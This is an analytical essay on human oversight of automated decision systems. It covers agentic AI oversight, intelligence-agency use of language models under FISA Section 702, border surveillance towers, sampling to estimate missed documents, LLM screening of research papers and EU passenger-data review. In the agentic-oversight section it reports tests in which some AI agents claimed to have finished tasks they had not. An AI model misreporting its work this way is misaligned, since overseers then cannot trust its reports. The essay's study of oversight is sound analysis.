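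The idea of meaningful human control may also combine concerns that should be kept separate. Wilson and colleagues report that the philosopher Linda Eggert criticises it on three counts: compliance, dignity and responsibility. In the allowance office, these call for different remedies. Better selection software might bring more decisions into line with the law, but it would not give the applicant a hearing or settle who is responsible for a refusal. Meeting the applicant would show her respect, but the official might still not have the letter.

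Sterz and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by choosing one aim, reducing risk. They see no obvious conflict between their conditions and other aims, such as accuracy or accountability. That is probably too optimistic, since a human reviewer's different roles can require different powers. Faas and colleagues are more careful, suggesting that an overseer meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes needs knowledge and a real causal connection to the result, while these may matter less if the aim is only better performance. Anyone who calls control meaningful should therefore state its aim.

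Wilson and colleagues make a different complaint, that mentioning a human can give false reassurance. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean presenting a system in the best light by mentioning a human without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They criticise the phrase "human in the loop" because they think the metaphor itself misleads. In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the machine. But when colleagues keep someone "in the loop", they pass on information and do not normally expect that person to act. The official with ten papers is in the loop mainly in this weaker sense, but the public is likely to imagine the stronger one.

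This is partly an argument for meaningful human control, a phrase people adopted because having a human present was not enough. But an agency can easily call its human control meaningful, just as it can easily add a person to a process. Wilson and colleagues would ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can become merely symbolic. They offer a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors what and what powers they have. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This kind of exercise can help find a gap in a plan before anyone gets hurt, but it cannot show that the overseers will catch mistakes once the system is running.

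### Setting the terms in advance

AI agents make these difficulties worse, because they take many small steps and a person who approved each one would lose the benefit of using them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. In one week it declines several meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall disproportionately on them. She considers supervising students an important part of her job and would object to this pattern, but she could not detect it from any single refusal.

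The agent tracked her proximal reasons, the ones close to each action, but not her distal reasons, which are the broader plans, values and duties behind them. Baum and colleagues argue that she has to set out the distal reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reviews what the agent did over many cases and revises the agenda. Nathan Wood makes a similar argument about weapons, that limits set in advance can preserve control and responsibility even when nobody supervises the attack.

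For this to work, the technology must meet three requirements. It must let her express the agenda as reasons that other reasons can outweigh, rather than as a closed list of rules (articulability). She must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, both in single actions and across many (inspectability). Her revisions must reach the agent reliably and in good time (modifiability).

In the allowance office, a review of several hundred refusals might show that applicants with old diagnoses lose unusually often, which would lead somebody to the assistant's rule for selecting papers. Even the power to call for every paper does not reveal such a pattern. The review would need a record of the papers the assistant left out as well as those it chose.

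Baum and colleagues concede that their framework cannot prevent "oversight theatre", in which agendas and inspection records only make the paperwork more convincing, but they argue that it makes such theatre easier to identify. They hold that the head of the group must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. She owes the neglected student an explanation, and should be blamed only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. They would postpone using the agent if the technology cannot meet the three requirements. They cite tests of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, a serious problem for anyone who relies on the agents' own reports.

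Baum and colleagues' answer is clearest when one person sets the terms for agents that act on her behalf. They leave shared oversight, and cases where an institution takes that person's place, for later work. In an allowance office, for example, the ministry may set the purposes, a contractor may write the selection rule and an official may sign the decisions.

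## Whether data that only a machine has read has been looked at

The applicant in the allowance office lost her claim because the official never read her doctor's letter. In contrast, people whose messages an intelligence agency has intercepted may hope that nobody reads them. If software scans a million messages and an analyst opens ten, it may seem that nobody has looked at the others.

The American judge Richard Posner (2005) gave the best-known defence of this view in a newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". The privacy blog TeachPrivacy quotes his reason, that "a computer is not a sentient being", and calls the argument "quite startling and troublesome". Computers first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. Posner added that this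 sifting protects privacy because it keeps officers from reading most of the data.

The argument depends on two claims. The first is that people lose privacy only when another person learns something about them. The second is that nobody learns anything when a machine sifts data. If both are true, an agency could scan everyone's messages and invade the privacy only of those whose messages an officer later opens.

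### What people can lose before anyone reads

Many legal scholars agree that an invasion of privacy needs a human observer. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, describes this as the prevailing view. It quotes Bruce Boyden, who holds that a computer "cannot itself spy on people", and Matthew Tokson, who holds that violations of privacy expose us to an observer "capable of judging us". This fits ordinary experience, since spam filters process most people's private emails and hardly anyone is embarrassed by it.

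On a rival view, people lose privacy when they lose control over who can learn about them. Suppose a landlord secretly copies a tenant's key and never uses it. He has learned nothing, but she no longer controls who can enter her home. Posner's defenders can reply that the landlord has only put her privacy at risk. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the claim much less important in practice, because the risk also needs rules. An agency that keeps unread messages can open them years later, under a different government with different interests.

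Scanning can also change how people behave. Someone who believes that certain words will attract attention may avoid them, and if the agency keeps its list secret, a cautious person will avoid many others too. This can happen without a human reader or even a working scanner, as long as people believe they are being scanned. One could call this a harm to free expression rather than to privacy, which would leave Posner's definition of privacy intact, but then his argument, even if sound, would not show that sifting is harmless.

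The claim that nobody learns anything when a machine sifts data is the weaker of the two. It holds only if nobody sees the machine's results, and no agency would want such a machine. At a passenger unit, for example, an analyst reads the bookings of the few travellers selected by their scores, and learns something about them just from the fact that they were flagged.

How much an automated search reveals depends on what it can detect. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* cites the US Supreme Court's reasoning that a drug-sniffing dog does not violate a reasonable expectation of privacy because it reacts only to drugs. A search for one known phone number is limited in a similar way, but a language model that can answer any question about the data is not. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, thinks an observer's intelligence should not determine whether privacy has been invaded,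 but it accepts that a more intelligent eavesdropper, human or machine, will flag and retain better information. Posner's argument is therefore strongest when software looks for one narrow thing and immediately deletes everything else.

### When an agency has "collected" a message

Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on American intelligence, restricts how agencies collect, keep and share information about "United States persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents. The order does not define collection, as Feldman (2026) points out in *The Collection Fallacy*, but the agencies' own rules do.

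Under an older Department of Defense rule, data acquired electronically counted as collected "only when it has been processed into intelligible form". Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* reports that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, explained the idea by comparing the data held by the National Security Agency (NSA) to a library in which very few of the books are ever read. The blog replies that, by this reasoning, a friend with thousands of books at home has collected only those he has read. The rule's wording was stricter than Clapper's comparison, since software can make a message intelligible without anybody reading it. But an agency could still store raw intercepts for years without having "collected" them.

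Feldman explains that under the department's current manual, which dates from 2016, information generally counts as collected when part of an agency receives it, so a stored message counts even if no person or program has opened it. On this point the rules have moved away from Posner's position. They still exclude data that only passes through a system and data that somebody views without saving or using it.

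AI models fit these categories badly. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued interim guidance that buying a commercial model does not count as collecting the data used to train it. If an agency then trains the model further on protected information about Americans, the usual rules on querying, keeping and sharing apply. Feldman objects that such a model contains no separate records to search or delete, only numbers adjusted by training, although he acknowledges that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. He expects cautious agencies to give up building their own models and rely on commercial ones they cannot inspect.

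### When a search counts as a query

Once an agency has collected messages, the rules on searching them matter more. The main example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let American agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court instead reviews the agencies' procedures once a year. The agencies also collect the messages that Americans send to those targets.

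A query retrieves this material using one or more search terms. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* lists the usual conditions: before searching, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad and record a justification based on facts. At the NSA, a lawyer must also approve any search that uses an American's name or other identifier.

In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures to separate "processing" from querying. Machines may identify, label and organise messages without meeting the conditions for a query, as long as they don't present information for human inspection or make "affirmative use" of it. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) describes processing as preparation, such as indexing, that is often necessary before an analyst can run a query. The court approved the change. A year later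 it approved a CIA system that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst makes a query.

The court partly agreed with Posner. It saw the labelling of messages as a small intrusion because the messages have no effect until somebody retrieves or uses them. But it did not accept that harm requires a human reader. An algorithm might put an American on a no-fly list, for instance, without anyone having read that person's messages. The court therefore wanted the query rules to cover such automated actions.

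*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* turns this reasoning into a test of observability. Under this test, information inside an automated system invades nobody's privacy until others can perceive it, whether directly or through an action such as refusing to let someone board a plane. The test improves on Posner's account but gives little weight to what happens before the information comes out. Suppose a model labels an American's messages "possible extremist contact" as they arrive. The label counts as harmless while it stays in the database, but it will help determine whose messages appear when an analyst later searches for extremists.

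Agencies can also disagree with their overseers about what counts as a query. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool for searching Section 702 data, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours reform. The FBI did not count the tool's searches for Americans as queries, record reasons for them or obtain the required approvals, and nobody can now say how many there were. The department reported that it had switched the tool off in early 2025, but newspapers later described a classified court opinion of March 2026 about a similar FBI tool and others at the NSA and CIA. In October, Laperruque accused the government of breaking the law to hide its misconduct from the public in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026).

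### Five thousand messages and a one-page summary

Suppose an analyst investigating a foreign arms dealer asks a language model to summarise 5,000 intercepted messages on one page. The model processes all the messages, but the analyst reads only the page. One line states that an American doctor is treating the dealer's daughter for leukaemia. Another states that none of the dealer's other American contacts discusses weapons.

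The analyst has learned something private about the doctor and the child without opening a message, so they have lost privacy even by Posner's standard, which concerns what a person learns. It is harder to say whether the other Americans have. The analyst may not know their names and has read nothing they wrote, but now believes something about all of them because a machine processed their correspondence. A keyword search could have shown only that certain words were absent. The summary may also be wrong, and the analyst could not tell from the page alone.

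The request would probably count as a query, because it uses words to retrieve the contents of messages. The court treats everything from the search terms to the retrieval as a single action. The analyst would therefore have to record a reason. But other protections depend on what a person types or notices. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argued in July that using language models for this work erodes the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties, and the arms dealer case shows how that could happen.

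| Safeguard | What it assumes | In the arms dealer case |
|---|---|---|
| A reason recorded before each query | An analyst chooses the search | One reason covers 5,000 messages, far more than the analyst would have read |
| Approval to search for an American at the NSA | The search contains the American's name or other identifier | The request names only the dealer, but the answer describes the doctor |
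| Deletion of irrelevant information about Americans | Somebody notices that it is irrelevant | Nobody sees the messages that the summary leaves out |
| Masking of Americans' identities before sharing | Somebody recognises the person as American and identifiable | The summary may omit the doctor's name but identify her by her patient |

An agency could program a model to do some of these tasks. The model might delete irrelevant messages more consistently than a tired analyst, and the court thought that automated processing could sometimes increase privacy. But somebody would have to check that the model worked. Language models also remove an unwritten protection, which is that analysts have time to read only a small part of what their agency holds.

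*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that people must continue to start the queries, because current AI probably cannot give a factual reason for a search before it has seen the data. This requirement does not extend to reading what the search retrieves.

The public does not know how closely the secret systems resemble this example. The Texas note infers from redacted documents that the approved tools probably work like a search engine enhanced with a language model. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* quotes a report that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on material collected under the Act. In Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, former government officials urged Congress to ask whether the court has received a full description of every AI system in the Section 702 programme.

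ODNI's 2023 account of processing is a partial defence, because an analyst must still run a query before anyone inspects what the machine has prepared. It predates Patel's article by three years and does not cover an analyst who reads a summary instead of the messages.

### What Congress might change

Section 702, the law containing these safeguards, was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, and Congress had not rewritten the safeguards by early December. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March, for one year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore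 the law. As of 18 November, it was unsettled whether Congress would do so through the annual defence bill.

Critics want agencies to obtain a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires one. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that a federal district court held in 2025 that it does, while the surveillance court takes the view that it does not. The group supports a bill that would require a warrant, partly to prevent AI analysis of Americans' communications without one.

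Such a rule would help an American whose name an analyst types into the system, but if it applied only to searches using an American's identifiers, it would not help the doctor. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search made to access or locate information about Americans. That would close some gaps, including the one she sees in the FBI's filtering tools, but it would not cover the search in the example, because the analyst was looking for information about the dealer. To protect the doctor, the law would have to regulate the model's output as well as the analyst's request.

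### British intelligence agencies

The campaign group Privacy International raised similar concerns about Britain in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. The group concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It thinks the systems can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also finds that British agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance statute, leaves serious gaps.

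Little evidence is available about actual use. Privacy International acknowledges that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. Its legal findings do not depend on those assumptions. It recommends stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

The official position it quotes is much more favourable to AI. In 2024 the then heads of MI6 and the CIA said that their agencies were using AI to "improve intelligence activities", including by summarising and by finding key information in a "sea of data", and were training it to test the security of their own operations. Their statement came two years before the group's findings, so it is not a response to them. It leaves open whether the agencies consider a message examined when an officer has read only the summary.

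## What the system leaves out

An officer who has read only a summary cannot question a message that the summary omits. Similarly, a person who reviews only hits never sees the misses.

More careful review does not change this. The usual measure is recall, the share of all real cases that a search finds. In the invented passenger example, the middle threshold flagged 16 of the 20 drug couriers, a recall of 80 per cent. If an analyst reviews those hits and mistakenly dismisses two couriers, recall falls to 70 per cent. If the analyst makes no mistakes at all, it stays at 80 per cent. In general,

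recall after review = recall of the system × share of correct hits that the reviewer keeps.

The last term cannot exceed one, so a person who approves hits can lower recall but never raise it.

### Border towers that alert agents

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has more than 800 surveillance towers along the country's borders. Gullo (2026) reports in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* that the department plans to have 2,300 by 2034. Newer towers, many of them built by the defence company Anduril, use computer vision to pick out people, vehicles and animals and alert agents. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (U.S. Congress, 2025) restricts its tower funding to systems that CBP has accepted as autonomous, which must, among other things, be able to adjust their operation "without the active engagement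 of personnel".

DHS (2023) told Congress that the towers show agents potential threats, and that the agents then decide what to do. In its list of AI systems, the department also denies that the towers are "high-impact", a label that would bring extra safeguards, on the grounds that the AI "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it has learned to recognise. Froude (2026) rejects this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, arguing that a tower, unlike a pair of binoculars, also selects what to ignore. Since agents cannot scan the whole border themselves, she says, the alerts "dictate where armed government forces are dispatched".

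Froude overstates what an alert does, because agents can decline to act on one and sometimes have nobody to send. They also have other sources of information, such as ground sensors and drones. Her argument is stronger when a tower fails to detect somebody, because then there is no alert and agents have nothing to decide. An agent who ignores an alert has still made a decision, though perhaps a bad one.

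Alerts may soon trigger a response without an agent's decision. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) describes government records from November about drones that would take off automatically within five minutes of an alert. US Customs and Border Protection was still researching the market and had not decided to buy any.

The best public evidence of what the system misses comes from deaths. José Morales Bernal, who walked into New Mexico on 8 April 2024, died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest surveillance tower. O'Donnell and Guo (2026) report in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that he was within range of three towers. Landfill employees spotted him before the Border Patrol did, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarises their investigation for MIT Technology Review.

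The investigation compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. It counted more than 1,050 deaths within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. Current and former agents and officials described algorithms that classified groups of people as cattle, crossings that the towers missed, and alerts that there were too few agents to answer.

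*She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) covers the mountains east of San Diego, where the problem is especially pronounced. Reporters counted at least 138 cases there in four years in which someone's remains lay within range of a tower. According to *Media Monitor*, the investigation estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the spots.

These figures do not show how many people the software missed. Anduril replied, correctly, that a death near a tower does not mean the tower failed to detect the person. The tower may have been out of order, or may have raised an alert that nobody answered. CBP could often tell these explanations apart by comparing each death with whatever records it kept from the towers nearby. According to *Media Monitor*, sources told the reporters that CBP has never done such an audit. CBP says it evaluates the towers on detection,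 among other things.

Deaths also show only a small part of the problem. If every tower misses a man and he reaches a city safely, there is no record of him to count.

### Who decides what to discard

The towers discard detections by category, and the people who train the software decide what belongs in each category. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) quotes a contractor who describes models trained to distinguish a cow from a person, and a person with a rifle from one with a backpack. The agents who receive the alerts may have had no part in choosing the training examples.

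A **threshold** discards every case that scores below it. Passenger units set theirs openly, but users can also set one without noticing by how they word an instruction. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts that asked language models to pick relevant research papers, and assumed that a full review takes about 67 weeks. The prompts with the highest recall found 98.8 per cent of the relevant papers and would save just over one week. The prompts that scored best on a measure balancing recall against false inclusions would save more than eight weeks but found only 72.2 per cent, so a manager who chose them by looking only at the time saved would lose more than a quarter of the relevant papers.

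**Ranking** keeps every result, but in an order set by the software's designer, and the reader stops when time or patience runs out. A lawyer who reads the first 2,000 of 50,000 search results has in effect discarded the other 48,000. Some reviewers stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) cites studies in which this rule often missed many of the relevant documents or saved little work. A reviewer could miss a whole group of relevant emails if they use unusual words and the software therefore places them far down the list.

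The person who writes the request for a **summary** and the developers who trained the model both influence what the summary leaves out. Neither sets a cut-off that a reader could inspect or move, and the summary has no score or position in a list.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers have worked on this problem for years, because parties to a lawsuit may have to find the relevant documents among millions of emails and hand them over. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read down the ranking until they decide to stop. The other side then has good reason to ask what is in the unread documents, which the lawyers can check by reading a random sample.

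*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population. If *F* is the number of relevant documents found, *D* the size of the discarded pile and *e* the elusion rate, then

recall = *F* / (*F* + *eD*).

A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. In the passenger example, 4 of the 99,000 travellers who were not flagged were couriers. The elusion rate was only 0.004 per cent, but the rule missed one courier in five.

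Suppose a company's software discards one million documents. Lawyers draw 300 of them at random and find nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the million is relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, so the lawyers can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the discarded documents are relevant. When a sample contains nothing relevant, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. One per cent of a million is 10,000, so the result is compatible with the loss of 10,000 relevant documents, though the true number may be zero.

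The table shows what larger clean samples would establish. The last two columns give the lowest recall compatible with the result for reviews that found 9,000 and 90 relevant documents, respectively.

| Documents sampled, none relevant | Upper bound on elusion | Relevant documents that may be lost | Lowest recall if 9,000 found | Lowest recall if 90 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 47% | 1% |
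| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 99% | 47% |

In a lawsuit with thousands of relevant documents, it is reasonable to read 3,000 more for some assurance. When the target is rare, a sample of that size gives almost no assurance, because even a tiny elusion rate could mean that the review missed more relevant documents than it found. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the four missed couriers, a passenger unit would have to check about 52,000 of the 99,000 unflagged travellers. Somebody would have to search their luggage, because reading their bookings would not be enough.

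The test takes less work if reviewers draw more of the sample from cases just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. They must then correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the elusion rate, and they learn less about cases that the system wrongly scored far below the threshold.

Legal reviewers have not always followed the statistics closely when choosing sample sizes. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the number needed to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If a million documents are discarded, two percentage points is 20,000 documents. The actual error is smaller when few documents are relevant, but the right sample size still depends on how many relevant documents the parties can tolerate missing.

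A team can also misuse the test by repeating it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common procedure in which lawyers sample the unread documents and stop if they find nothing relevant. If they find something, they use the sample to train the software further, continue the review and test again later. Each new test is another chance to pass by luck. If 1 per cent of the unread documents are relevant, a sample of 300 will contain nothing relevant about 5 per cent of the time. If the share stays at 1 per cent over ten tests, the chance that at least one sample contains nothing relevant rises to about 40 per cent.

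At an intelligence agency, sampling would also intrude on people's privacy, because an analyst would have to read some of the private messages that the software had filtered out and that would otherwise have gone unread.

### Language models that screen research papers

Researchers who write systematic reviews also need to know what they have missed, because a review is meant to cover all the studies on a question. They first screen titles and abstracts, often several thousand, and then read the full text of the papers that remain. Many teams now test language models for the first step. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* states that wrongly excluding a paper is generally a more serious mistake than wrongly including one. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains that a person will presumably catch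 a wrong inclusion when reading the full text.

The most informative comparison is by Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. For a review of how people interpret one another's gaze, they had 1,131 records screened nine ways: by the lead researcher, by a team of four trained students, and in seven runs with versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. The topic was difficult because a paper can mention eye tracking without being about the social meaning of gaze. People took no part in the models' individual decisions, but the lead researcher judged every available full text.

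None of the nine found all 316 papers that she eventually judged eligible. Both human methods and two GPT-5.4 runs found 82 to 83 per cent. The best run, with Gemini 3.1, found 84 per cent but sent more papers on for full reading. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records in one file instead of twelve smaller ones, its recall dropped from 83 to 67 per cent. The study's design cannot prove that file size caused the drop, but anyone who uploads the records may unknowingly be making a choice that affects which papers are found.

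Even these recall figures come from an incomplete search for missed papers. The team sought a paper's full text if at least one of four selected screenings, two by people and two by models, had kept it. Nobody then checked the 209 records that all four had rejected, and any eligible papers among them would lower the recall of all four. The lead researcher had earlier removed 4,160 records by title alone, and the study did not test the accuracy of that step. Checking a random sample from both groups of records would have helped to estimate how many eligible papers were missed.

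Other studies divide the work between people and models in different ways.

**The model filters first, and people read what passes.** *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* used GPT-4o this way. In the original review, the model would have cut the records for people to screen from 11,939 to 3,004 without losing any paper the team included in the end. It would have excluded 25 papers people had wanted to read in full. In a later update of 334 records, it kept only 58 per cent of the papers people had picked for full reading, but again lost none that the team included.

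*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews. Two of the models found between 90 and 100 per cent of the eligible studies at the title and abstract stage, and the third found 77 to 89 per cent. The reviews contained 20 to 70 eligible studies each, so finding 90 per cent could mean missing two studies out of 20. The paper scored the models against people's decisions, so a study that people had overlooked could not count as a miss.

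**People settle the doubtful cases.** *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* measured recall of 67.5 per cent for one model and 80 per cent for another, and concluded that neither was fit to exclude papers on its own. Human reviewers resolved disagreements and uncertain cases. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) had two models make assessments without seeing each other's, and sent any disagreements to people. It warns that models may fail in similar ways. If both models make the same mistake about a paper, there is no disagreement to send to people for review.

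**The model gives a second or third opinion.** *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model* proposes that people could do the primary screening while a model also screens, and a person could reconcile the results. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested GPT-5 alongside two human reviewers at the full-text stage. This saves less work, but the model can draw attention to papers that people overlooked, and people still see the papers the model would have rejected. They may still fail to recognise that a paper is eligible. In Figalová and colleagues' study, careful human screeners missed more than one eligible paper in six.

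### Other ways to look for misses

Users who can change the threshold can lower it for a while and see what else appears. This is quick and needs no statistics. It reveals cases that the system nearly flagged, but it also produces more false hits. It does little to reveal a group of people whom the software has labelled as cattle with high confidence.

Showing people a list of what the software left out works well for small files. In the allowance office, a list of the fifty omitted papers, with dates and titles, might have revealed the doctor's letter within a minute. A list of a million documents would be useless unless the reader could search it, and a list of every unflagged traveller would expose innocent people to more scrutiny.

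A second search by another method can find misses that neither a lower threshold nor a list would reveal. It can also help to estimate how many remain. Suppose one search finds 80 relevant documents and another finds 60, with 48 found by both. The first search found 48 of the 60 documents in the second, or 80 per cent. If the searches are independent, the first search's recall is probably about 80 per cent, which implies about 100 relevant documents in all. Together the searches found 92, so about eight are still missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

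Estimating recall from the overlap between two searches gives too high a figure when the searches share a weakness. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions, and 29 eligible papers appeared in only one of the two runs. Keeping every paper that either run kept would have raised recall from about 83 to 87 per cent. But each run found roughly 94 per cent of the eligible papers that the other found, so a researcher who treated the runs as independent would have estimated each run's recall at about 94 per cent instead of 83. A second search is more informative if it uses different data or a different kind of judgement, such as a keyword search alongside a language model, or ground patrols alongside cameras.

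## Checking the people and faces a system flags

A reviewer who cannot see what the system missed can still protect people whom it flagged by mistake. The system narrows many cases to a small number of hits, and the reviewer narrows them further. How well this works depends on how many of the hits are false and how well the reviewer can tell false hits from correct ones.

### Why most hits can be false

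At 60 points, 984 of the 1,000 hits from the first section's invented targeting rule were false, because drug couriers were so rare among the passengers. To see what a second filter adds, it helps to use odds, meaning the number of real cases compared with the number of other cases. For any filter,

odds after = odds before × (share of real cases kept ÷ share of other cases kept).

The rule raises the odds of finding a courier by a factor of about 81, from one for about every 5,000 other passengers to one for about every 61 among the passengers it flags. It would have to raise the odds by a factor of about 5,000 for half its hits to be correct.

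Now suppose the reviewer correctly dismisses 886 of the 984 false hits and mistakenly dismisses two couriers.

| Stage | Couriers | Other travellers | Other travellers per courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 20 | 99,980 | 4,999 |
| Hits | 16 | 984 | 61.5 |
| Hits the reviewer passes on | 14 | 98 | 7 |

This reviewer is right about nine hits in ten, but seven of every eight people the officers stop at the airport are innocent. For most of the people stopped to be couriers, a reviewer who kept all 16 couriers would have to keep fewer than 16 of the 984 false hits.

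The calculation needs the reviewer's error rates on flagged passengers, which may be higher than on ordinary passengers. Someone who can easily tell a courier from a typical holidaymaker may struggle with holidaymakers who were flagged because their bookings resemble a courier's. A reviewer will also add little by only rechecking the characteristics that the rule scored, and is most useful when they know something that the rule did not use.

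### What EU law asks of the reviewer

The EU's passenger data directive makes the second filter compulsory by requiring passenger information units to have a person review every match individually. The European Commission's review of the directive (2020) gives the example of a passenger who has the same name as someone else in a police database. Automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11 per cent to other authorities. In 2018 the figures were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent.

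These statistics became important in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to its country's passenger data law. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that at least five out of six people the systems identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false hits. The Commission's rounded percentages give 84 per cent for 2018 and about 81 per cent for 2019, so "about five in six" is more accurate than "at least".

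That figure is really the share of hits that reviewers dismissed. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a courier, the dismissal counts as the machine's mistake, and if the analyst forwards a hit on an innocent traveller, the hit counts as correct. The figure therefore does not measure the accuracy of either the machine or the analyst.

The digital rights network EDRi argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that such an error rate should have been enough to show that the automated analysis is unsuitable. The arithmetic above weakens this objection, because a system that is right one time in six narrows the search a great deal when real cases are one in thousands. But a false hit still does harm even if the reviewer dismisses it, because an official has by then examined an innocent person's travel. The Commission itself considers this a greater interference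 with people's rights than storing their data.

The Court upheld the directive, on a strict reading of it. It held that false hits limit the system's suitability without destroying it, and that suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. It therefore set conditions for that check:

- Member states must give analysts clear and precise rules, and each unit must set objective review criteria, so that analysts treat similar passengers alike.
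- The analyst must check whether the person may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. If the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the hit on.
- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The authorities that receive a hit must take the result of the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the machine's.

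Passengers must also be able to understand how the targeting and review criteria work so that they can decide whether to go to court, but they need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the targeting criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. One reason was that the individual review may become redundant if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger. An analyst who sees only a score has nothing specific to check, whereas one who knows that the booking scored points for a cash payment and a strange detour can look for an innocent explanation of both.

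Objective criteria should make analysts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the criteria tell analysts to dismiss any passenger travelling with children, every analyst will dismiss a courier who brings a child.

### What the German figures show

The German federal government gave its passenger data figures for 2024 and 2025 in two answers to parliamentary questions, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Germany's passenger unit compares bookings with police databases and with "patterns", the German term for targeting rules. One passenger on one flight can trigger several technical hits, which the unit groups into a single case.

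| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Referrals from searches for objects | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Measures in searches for persons | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among those measures | 1,525 | 1,556 |

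Analysts reviewed every hit and forwarded 42 per cent of the cases in 2024 and 41 per cent in 2025, compared with one in six in the Commission's figures. German databases may produce better matches, or German analysts may dismiss fewer of them, and the published numbers fit either explanation.

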